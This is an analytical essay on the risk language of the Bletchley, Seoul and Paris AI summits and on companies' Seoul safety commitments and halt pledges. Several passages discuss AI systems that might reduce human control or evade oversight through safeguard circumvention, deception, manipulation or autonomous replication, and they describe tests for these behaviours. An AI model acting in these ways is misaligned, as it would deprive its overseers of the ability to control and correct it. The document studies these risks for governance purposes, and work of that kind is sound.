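| Narrow AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| Control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
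| Developers' duty | Covers "potentially dangerous" capabilities | Covers "potentially harmful" systems |

Negotiators kept "catastrophic" and replaced "significant" with "serious", which is at least as strong. The new wording no longer matches the top two grades of the British risk register, but the earlier match may have been a coincidence. Replacing "dangerous" with "harmful" softened the tone slightly.

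The change to the sentence on control matters more. The draft described AI systems that might try to gain influence and take control away from people, much like a section of the UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper headed "Future AI systems might actively reduce human control". The final text has only "issues of control". A specialist will recognise the same concern in "alignment with human intent", but a minister reading quickly could take those words to mean ordinary software faults. Negotiators removed the clearest account of how one kind of catastrophe might happen, while keeping the word "catastrophic".

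Neither version shows who asked for these changes. The European Commission seems unlikely to have opposed the draft's wording, since it wanted the approach to fit its own AI law and, according to Milligan and Deutsch, included loss of control among its concerns. The UK government, as host, does not seem to have objected to "dangerous" either. Its press release that day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still refers to "potentially dangerous" capabilities when describing developers' duty.

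Debate at the summit probably had no effect on the clause. Officials had aimed to settle the text by 25 October, and Britain released it near the start of the meeting. The Washington Post took the timing as a sign that governments had already agreed on as much as they could.

Delegates nevertheless discussed existential risk that same day. The summary of the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, says that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". That second point is worded almost identically to a sentence in the British paper on future risks. Language about existential threats was therefore acceptable in a chair's summary, but was not in the text that 28 countries endorsed.

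### China's endorsement

Britain invited China because of the kind of harm the clause describes. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) commentary, the UK knew that China's interests in AI differed substantially from those of democratic countries, but thought China had to be there to address potential catastrophic harms. The invitation was controversial. Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer under President Trump who was by then at Scale AI, told The Washington Post that he was "extremely disappointed". He thought it was a mistake to believe China would do what it said.

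Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session beside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called AI governance "a common task faced by humanity" and said China wanted more dialogue on how to assess risks and keep the technology under human control. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, reports that he also attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day. Officials did not publicly acknowledge his presence at the time. Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions among like-minded countries. Global Times quoted a Chinese analyst who saw this as an attempt to form a "small circle" against China.

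There is little evidence that China weakened the draft. Wu spoke openly about human control, the subject of the sentence that changed most, and the Chinese state newspaper's paraphrase was stronger than the agreed text. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) cites a Financial Times report that several Chinese academics at the summit had also signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". None of this shows what Chinese officials said in private, because the academics did not speak for their government and the newspaper article was not a statement of its negotiating position.

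By endorsing the declaration alongside the United States, China showed that it was willing to accept the word "catastrophic." The Carnegie Endowment commentary reports that concern about catastrophic risks has grown in China's AI community since then, though Bletchley may have been only one of several causes.

### How people reacted in 2023

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, called the declaration "a landmark achievement" and described its content precisely, saying the leading AI powers had agreed "on the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI". Others praised the agreement itself more than its wording. Meyer found few firm commitments in the declaration but considered it a promising start on a subject that very few people had seen as a serious threat before 2023. Li Zonghui, a Chinese legal scholar, told Global Times that people would one day look back on it as the origin of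 AI governance.

Critics of the summit's priorities argued that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from people AI was already harming. US Vice President Kamala Harris made this argument at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She gave the example of an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Michael Frank quotes the speech in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* and reports that many civil society groups saw the narrow agenda as a sign that powerful companies had captured the debate on AI safety. Most of the groups in London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley and met at the British Library instead.

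Some researchers doubted the warning. One, whose work the British discussion paper had cited, told the Science Media Centre that the idea of an existential threat "diverts attention from the genuine issues". The researcher's findings suggested that language models had not really developed the unexpected new skills that are a common reason for fearing them.

The complaint about distraction is stronger against the summit's agenda than against the declaration, which avoids the word "existential" and calls for urgent action on everyday harms. Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, a British professional body for computing, welcomed the text for its attention to present problems. In ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, he singled out disinformation as "more pressing than speculation about existential risk". Alexandra Reeve Givens, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said ministers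 in her session seemed to agree that they had to address both frontier risks and current harms. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in training advanced AI, reported a "surprising consensus" that it was possible to do both.

By then, people on both sides were using the word "existential". The summary of the roundtable on AI in society applied it to threats to democracy and human rights, while the roundtable on loss of control used it in the British paper's sense. If the declaration had included the word, it would have needed a definition, and negotiators would probably have struggled to agree on one. By using "catastrophic", they could express grave concern without having to define "existential".

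Other critics objected that the text was vague. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". At the summit, Dario Gil, IBM's research director, asked for more rigorous language than "frontier model". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already dismissed the term as "undefinable" in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He objected that it left existing models outside regulation. These criticisms are harder to answer, because the clause uses undefined words for both the harm and the capabilities that might cause it.

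Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later wrote the RUSI commentary on the Paris summit, told ITPro that the real test would be cooperation on "the concrete governance steps that need to follow". He hoped governments at the next summit, in South Korea, would agree on international standards and monitoring, and on which standards each country could set for itself.

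## What ministers at Seoul meant by "severe risks"

Governments agreed on three texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and only the Seoul Ministerial Statement describes a grave class of danger from frontier AI. Ministers used the word "severe" in it eight times. Leaders had adopted the other two texts, the Seoul Declaration and its annexed Statement of Intent, a day earlier. Neither of those contains "severe", and none of the three contains "catastrophic".

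### Three texts in two days

The leaders of ten countries and the EU met online on 21 May. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, opened the summit by saying that it would widen the discussion to innovation and inclusivity, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders accordingly called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They referred to danger only in general terms, such as "the broad range of risks from AI".

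The Statement of Intent is about the science of AI safety. Leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to build an international network that would include AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test and research advanced models. They said this work "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating tests together. They used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" three times. The lack of a harm clause means little here because a text about research methods has little need for one.

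All eleven signatories of the leaders' texts signed the ministers' text the next day, which warned of "severe risks", according to the copies from the Australian Department of Industry. Quoting only the Seoul Declaration could therefore give the wrong impression that governments had stopped warning of grave harm within six months.

The ministers met in person on 22 May and wanted "actionable items" to carry out the leaders' priorities. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) uses "severe" eight times, six in the phrase "severe risks" and two to describe risks that "would be severe" without safeguards. The word appears twice in paragraph 1.2, twice in 1.3, once in 1.4 and three times in W3, in the closing section on the way forward.

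### The two named risks

Ministers did not define "severe", but they gave two examples of capabilities that could create severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.

The word "meaningfully" sets a minimum level of assistance, but ministers did not say how high it is. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook gives a would-be attacker nothing new, so an evaluator has to compare what people can do with the model against what they could do without it. "Non-state actors" limits the example to terrorists, criminals and other private groups. It excludes a government that uses a frontier model in its own weapons programme, although the two weapons conventions that ministers cited in the same paragraph already prohibit such programmes for their members.

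Ministers also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. They probably drew some of their wording from the resolution, since both texts cover means of delivery, but they left out nuclear weapons.

The other example is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Ministers said a model might do this through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". Safeguard circumvention means getting round restrictions, such as a block on internet access. A model replicates autonomously if it copies itself to other computers and keeps running there, and it adapts if it changes itself to cope with new conditions. Replication and adaptation count only if they happen "without explicit human approval or permission", so an experiment in which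 researchers let a model copy itself would not qualify.

A propensity is a tendency, as opposed to an ability. Ministers included it in the example about oversight but not in the one about weapons. The difference makes sense because a person supplies the intention in a weapons plot, so evaluators mainly need to know how much the model can help. A model might evade oversight without anyone wanting it to, so they need to know both whether it can and whether it tends to.

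This passage is much more explicit than the Bletchley text, from which negotiators had cut a warning that AI systems might try to reduce human control. At Seoul, ministers restored the idea in more technical language, and 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries signed the statement. One of the three missing countries may have asked for the earlier cut. The change could also reflect the six more months officials had had to consider the subject, and the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which independent experts had just published.

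The Ministerial Statement does not mention cybersecurity or disinformation, two of Bletchley's concerns. However, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) that disinformation came up in a summit session on sustainability and resilience.

Cyberattacks could still count as severe risks even though ministers did not name them, because ministers wrote only that such risks "could" arise in the two ways they described. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies the Seoul wording to cyber risk. Still, a company that wanted to treat cyberattacks as a lesser problem could point to the omission.

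### Severity "without appropriate mitigations"

In paragraph 1.2, ministers wrote of risks that would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", and in W3 of risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A mitigation is anything that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users or protecting the model from theft.

The ministers' threshold concerns how dangerous a model would be with its safeguards removed. Suppose a model could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. If its developer put it online for anyone to download, the risk would be severe. If the developer kept it on its own servers, blocked dangerous requests and watched for suspicious users, the remaining risk might be small. The model would cross the threshold in both cases.

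This makes the condition stricter than it looks, because a company can't cite good filters to argue that its model is below the threshold. But the condition is permissive in that a developer may still release a model above the threshold if its mitigations are "appropriate". Ministers did not say who would judge that, and they set no limit on the risk that may remain.

Ministers did offer some criteria for assessing risk, which "may include" a model's capabilities and propensities, its likely uses and misuses, the setting in which people use it, and how well its safeguards withstand attack. An assessor could sensibly combine the two passages by first estimating the danger without safeguards and then testing whether the safeguards hold, though ministers did not prescribe this method.

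Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, distinguished the states' thresholds from those that AI companies had promised a day earlier. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she described the companies' thresholds as levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". She said countries would work together "to set thresholds where risks become severe". Neither her remarks nor the ministers' text specified any consequence for crossing a threshold set by states.

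### The plan to identify thresholds

In paragraph W3, ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risk becomes severe and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks.

A risk threshold is a level of expected damage, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, while a capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping a novice produce a toxin. Evaluators can test capabilities fairly directly, but they need further assumptions to estimate how much harm will follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that companies had increasingly defined their thresholds by capability, and that it was unclear whether this kept risk at an acceptable level. Ministers planned to use both approaches.

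The plan ends "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France. The table shows grades for this and the ministers' other main undertakings, using the same method as for Bletchley.

| Action | Verb | Who is to act | Qualifier | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish frameworks for managing frontier AI risks | "Recognize our role" | Each signatory | Only for "commercially or publicly available" models | None |
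| Promote credible external evaluations | "Recognize our increasing role" | Each signatory | Only where models "could pose severe risks" | None |
| Share best practices and test data | Plan | Signatories, through safety institutes or similar bodies | "as appropriate" | None |
| Collaborate on guidelines for safety testing | Plan | Signatories, through safety institutes or similar bodies | None | None |
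| Support future scientific reports on AI risk | Resolve | Signatories | None | None |
| Identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities | Plan | Signatories, with companies, civil society and academia | None | None |
| Develop proposals on thresholds | "Ambition" | Signatories, with companies, civil society and academia | "for consideration" | Before the Paris summit |
| Support an environment that favours AI innovation | "Committed" | Signatories | None | None |

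"Plan" is stronger than "affirm" because it concerns what the signatories themselves will do, but weaker than "resolve" because a government can drop a plan more easily than a resolution. The deadline applies only to the "ambition", which is weaker still. Governments hoped to have proposals ready for consideration by the Paris summit. A short paper from two or three governments, listing possible thresholds, would arguably have been enough. If no paper appeared, they would have missed their ambition without clearly breaking a promise.

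Even so, the plan is easier to check than most of the Bletchley undertakings because it specifies an output and a date. As of early 2026, nobody had published a universally accepted set of such thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

Another weakness, in the first row of the table, is that ministers recognised a role in establishing frameworks for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out any model that a company uses only internally. They did not repeat this limit for evaluations and thresholds.

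Ministers used "committed to" four times in the statement, about supporting innovation, making AI resources more available, promoting AI education and advancing AI technologies. They never used the phrase about safety. Their strongest verb there was "resolve", which they used to promise support for more scientific reports.

Many accounts of the plan made it sound firmer than this. The British press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024), a news agency report, called the ambition a "target". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that the governments would "set red lines", although the article noted that the statement lacked specificity.

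The term "red line" is misleading because it suggests a limit that nobody may cross, while the ministers' thresholds would mark the point at which a model needs safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) nevertheless treats the Seoul texts as the start of AI efforts resembling the bans on chemical weapons and landmines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that states agreed at Seoul to define thresholds and settle on responses to them, but ministers wrote nothing in W3 about responses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is closer to the text in writing that they "announced their intent", though they hoped to have only proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit.

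In a speech at the ministers' session, Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, called for agreed red lines, continuous testing for early warning signs, and protocols for responding if AI crossed risk thresholds. These responses might include mandatory human oversight until developers had proved the model safe. Ministers planned work on thresholds and testing guidelines, but not on response protocols. Without those protocols, governments could use a threshold to identify a dangerous model but would have no agreed way to respond.

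### Is "severe" weaker than "catastrophic"?

In ordinary English, "severe" is weaker than "catastrophic". A severe storm may do little lasting damage, while a catastrophic one destroys a town. Governments at Bletchley used "even catastrophic" for the worst harms, but the ministers at Seoul used no separate term for them.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, still used the stronger term "catastrophic risks" in its recommendations for the Seoul summit. Official language also varied. The UK Government's summit programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), refers to "serious AI risks". The official accounts do not explain why ministers settled on "severe".

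"Catastrophic" and "severe" cannot be ranked reliably against each other because they describe different things. The Bletchley declaration used "catastrophic" to describe harm, while the Seoul ministers' statement, which never uses the word "harm", used "severe" to describe risk. Risk normally combines the size of the damage with its likelihood, so a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions could be a severe risk, and so could a high chance of a poisoning that kills ten people. "Severe risks" can therefore include catastrophes, but a reader cannot assume that ministers had only catastrophes in mind.

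The examples from Seoul are much more useful than anything in the Bletchley harm clause because an evaluator could design tests from them. One test might compare how well volunteers plan a mock weapons project with and without a model's help. Another might place a model in an isolated computer network and check whether it copies itself. An evaluator would learn from the Bletchley text only that governments worried about biotechnology and "issues of control".

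Specific examples were valuable because people at the summit could not agree on basic terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told reporters in Seoul that he had asked everyone he met what safety meant to them and got a different answer each time. "I think that illustrates the problem," he said, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024).

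The examples still don't indicate the scale of harm. A chemical attack might kill nobody or thousands of people, and a model that evades oversight might only waste computing time. Ministers explained far better than governments had at Bletchley how things could go wrong, but they were no clearer about how much damage would follow.

The Seoul statement also gave less support to governments that would prefer to wait for more research. At Bletchley, the warning had led directly to a call for better understanding. At Seoul, ministers noted the importance of gathering more data and, in the same sentence, acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models. That acknowledgement makes it harder for a signatory to argue that research alone is enough, but it is not a commitment to prevent anything. The British press release again overstated the outcome,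 reporting that countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards".

So the change from "catastrophic" to "severe" is poor evidence that governments had become less worried. But a campaigner who wants to show that governments have accepted that AI could cause a disaster on the largest scale has to cite the Bletchley declaration, because the Seoul wording could refer to something much smaller.

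### China attended but did not sign

According to CSIS, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from the leaders' texts means little. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is more informative. The participants list in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names 20 governments, and only China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, the other Bletchley countries missing from the signatories, are not on the list.

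According to the British press release, China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same day that China was present but not part of the agreements. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives signed the ministers' statement, but China is not on the official list of signatories.

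The British, Japanese and South Korean accounts give no reason for China's decision. The British government said it looked forward to "continued engagement" with China. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, South Korea's presidential office thought China's participation could lead to its leaders joining later summits.

It seems unlikely that China objected to the warning itself, since it had accepted the word "catastrophic" only six months earlier. Chinese specialists were also familiar with the ideas in paragraph 1.4. Tse told the ministers about a recent meeting in Beijing where leading AI scientists had agreed on red lines that included deception and autonomous replication. The political language is not an obvious explanation either. Leaders had promised to protect "democratic values", but ministers left that phrase out of their text. China may have been reluctant to endorse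 a statement that built on the previous day's discussions, to which it had not been invited, although no official has confirmed this.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) takes China's decision as a sign that the consensus from Bletchley had limits. It also points out that Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the companies' pledges at the same summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Chinese government had not abandoned the summit series, since it signed the statement at the next summit, in Paris.

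## What companies promised about "severe risks" at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, a day before ministers in Seoul wrote of "severe risks", the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had promised to manage them by signing up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), describes the commitments as "secured" by the two governments. Only the companies promised anything in them, however.

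The companies promised more than the ministers did, although there is no penalty for breaking these voluntary commitments. They used "undertake" and "commit" about safety, where ministers mostly used "plan". Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, so outsiders could check whether it had met the deadline. In a safety framework, a company explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them.

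### From risk assessment to the promise to halt

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four form a sequence:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitors how close its models are to them.
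3. It explains how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. Examples include changing how the model behaves and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk that low.

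The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments", because a company decides in advance how to respond if a model reaches a given capability. In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving these processes, to give staff responsibility for them, to be open about how they carry them out, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

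### Who decides what is intolerable

The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" doesn't specify who decides. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary, wrote of risks "deemed by it", meaning by the company. That is the only reading that fits, since each company writes its own framework. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. They didn't define "severe" either, and their text contains neither of the examples that ministers gave the next day.

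"Severe" and "intolerable" also mean different things here. A company can acknowledge that its model would pose a severe risk without safeguards and still release it with safeguards it considers adequate.

A footnote lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, "implemented safeguards", the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Unlike the ministers, a company may therefore count its safeguards when it sets a threshold, so a model that could help design a pathogen might stay below the threshold as long as its filters worked. The footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, which ought to rule out purely rhetorical ones. It does not specify who should be able to make that assessment.

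Another footnote defines a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's home government is therefore the US government, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Under the commitments, companies should seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". The thresholds should also be consistent with international agreements those governments have joined, presumably including the Biological Weapons Convention. A country where millions of people use a model has no specific role unless the developer has its headquarters there.

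The commitments place no duties on governments. A home government may comment on a company's thresholds or receive information that the company keeps from the public, but no government has to do either, or to check whether a company has halted work on a dangerous model.

### Following one model through the clauses

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that biology graduates who use it get much further towards growing a known, dangerous virus than graduates who have only a search engine. People with only an introductory biology course still fail, even with the model. The table shows how the commitments apply to this model.

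| Stage | What the company promised | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment | Which tests to run, whether to test during training, and whether outsiders should repeat the tests |
| Setting a threshold | Publish one, with an explanation and specific examples | How much help, and to whom, makes the risk intolerable |
| Comparing the model with the threshold | Assess whether the model has breached it | How to interpret mixed results like these |
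| Adding safeguards | Explain how it will identify and apply them | Which safeguards to use and how well they must work |
| Judging the remaining risk | Continue only if the risk would stay below the threshold | Whether it would |
| Halting | Not develop or deploy the model if mitigations cannot keep the risk low enough | Whether it has reached that point, or should keep trying |
| Telling the public | Be open about how it carried out the earlier steps | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |

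The choice of threshold matters most, because every later step depends on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how much thresholds can vary. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the threshold at significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. The model in the example would probably have reached it. G42, an Emirati company, referred to someone with "only introductory biology experience", so the same model might have stayed below G42's threshold for known weapons.

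The company has almost as much freedom to judge the remaining risk. Its filters might block nearly every dangerous request but fail against a skilled tester who spends a week attacking them. The commitments contain no figure or standard for deciding whether such filters are adequate.

A company also has a reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that Anthropic came to see this incentive as a flaw in its own policy, under which crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

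The halt promise seems weaker than *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests. The paper describes it as a strong commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure, but the promise takes effect only after the developer has decided against its own product at every earlier stage.

Publishing a threshold still gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. If the developer in the example had named biology graduates in its framework and then released the model without safeguards, an employee or a journalist could point to the contradiction. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected in May 2024 that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

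### Who signed and who published a framework

The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese.

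*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites a civil society tracker that checked the original sixteen companies after the deadline. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The two results are compatible because METR's twelve include Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the sixteen.

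METR's total was still twelve in December 2025, so it seems no signatory that missed the deadline caught up that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection had no framework, although its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the British press release that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France.

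The deadline probably changed what some companies did. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that over half of the frameworks dated from 2025. If these are the twelve that METR had counted by March, at least seven companies published in the first three months of that year. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep the promise more easily because both had adopted frameworks in 2023.

Williams and Freund also counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is later but narrower, covering nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul. The table shows their frameworks, with Anthropic's entry updated to July.

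| Company | Framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
| Mistral | None published | – |
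| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | None published | – |

Twelve is therefore the best estimate for late 2026, although it relies on the earlier counts for the other seven companies. More than two years after Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the document they had promised to publish within nine months. In response to its low grade in the index, Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in whatever safety controls they need. This criticism of the grade may be fair, but at Seoul Mistral had accepted that developers would explain their own safeguards.

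### What happened to the halt promise

Some companies published a framework that left out some or all of the strongest promise. Of the twelve frameworks METR examined in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had neither. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written the whole promise into their own rules.

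Several of those six companies then weakened it. In April 2025, two months after the Paris deadline, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and the new version dropped that language.

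Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a company that acts responsibly alone may achieve little. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained catastrophic risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

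Williams and Freund note that the old promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version, from October 2024, extended this exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the loss of the pause commitment at first, but concluded that it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not follow in practice. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

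The Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concern about that risk. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies support the index's finding.

It is harder to say whether these revisions broke the Seoul commitments. The halt promise makes no exception for what competitors do, but the signatories also stated that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve as long as they explained the changes publicly. The halt promise is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise even that promise, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. However, the signatories justified the flexibility by "the evolving state of the science", while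 Anthropic's main reason was what its competitors might do.

When the companies signed, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt but said regulation would have to accompany it. Some regulation has followed. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law still lets each company set its own thresholds, and it covers only thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

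OpenAI came close to testing the halt promise in August 2026, when it found early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that finding and the Hugging Face break-in led the company to pause some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model with added protections two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). The Seoul commitments allow such a release if the remaining risk is low enough, and leave that judgement to OpenAI.

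## How to read the silence of the 2025 Paris statement

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks, and ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by then. The statement governments issued there contains no thresholds and no warning of catastrophic or severe harm. Many observers concluded that governments had lost interest in the danger. Whether they were right depends on whether the warning really is missing, whether anyone removed it, and what else could explain its absence.

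### What the text contains

The French presidency published the final text as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A statement can describe grave danger without using the word "catastrophic", so the table adds obvious alternatives and some terms from Bletchley and Seoul to the search.

| Search term | Times used | Context |
|---|---|---|
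| "catastrophic", "severe", "serious", "existential" | 0 | – |
| "harm", "danger", "threat" | 0 | – |
| "frontier", "threshold", "misuse", "control", "testing" | 0 | – |
| "security" | 0 | "Secure" appears twice, in lists of qualities that AI should have |
| "risk" | 1 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| "safety" | 4 | One general reference to "questions of safety" and three uses in the paragraph on earlier summits |

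"Information integrity" roughly means how far people can rely on the information around them. Signatories wrote that they "will keep addressing" risks to it, which requires nothing new of governments already doing so.

The Paris statement also omits the words "bias", "privacy" and "discrimination", although the Bletchley Declaration devoted a paragraph to everyday problems like these. The Paris statement mentions jobs, energy use, market concentration and consumer protection, but mostly as goals or subjects for study. It therefore contains little about harm of any kind, and a reader who searched only for "catastrophic" could wrongly assume that it omitted only the worst risks.

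The Paris statement does still mention safety. The word appears four times, although CSIS wrote that the concept "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". But one of the four is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and another is in "Trust and Safety", the phrase online platforms use for their work against abuse and false information. The promise about information integrity two sentences later suggests that the drafters may have had that meaning partly in mind.

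### "Commend" and "note"

The Paris signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which they call "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". In the same sentence they "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

"Note" is the weakest of the common verbs in these declarations. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a draft decision adopted on 7 September that year, describes both as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Paris statement isn't a UN document, but most of the countries that signed it use the same vocabulary at the UN.

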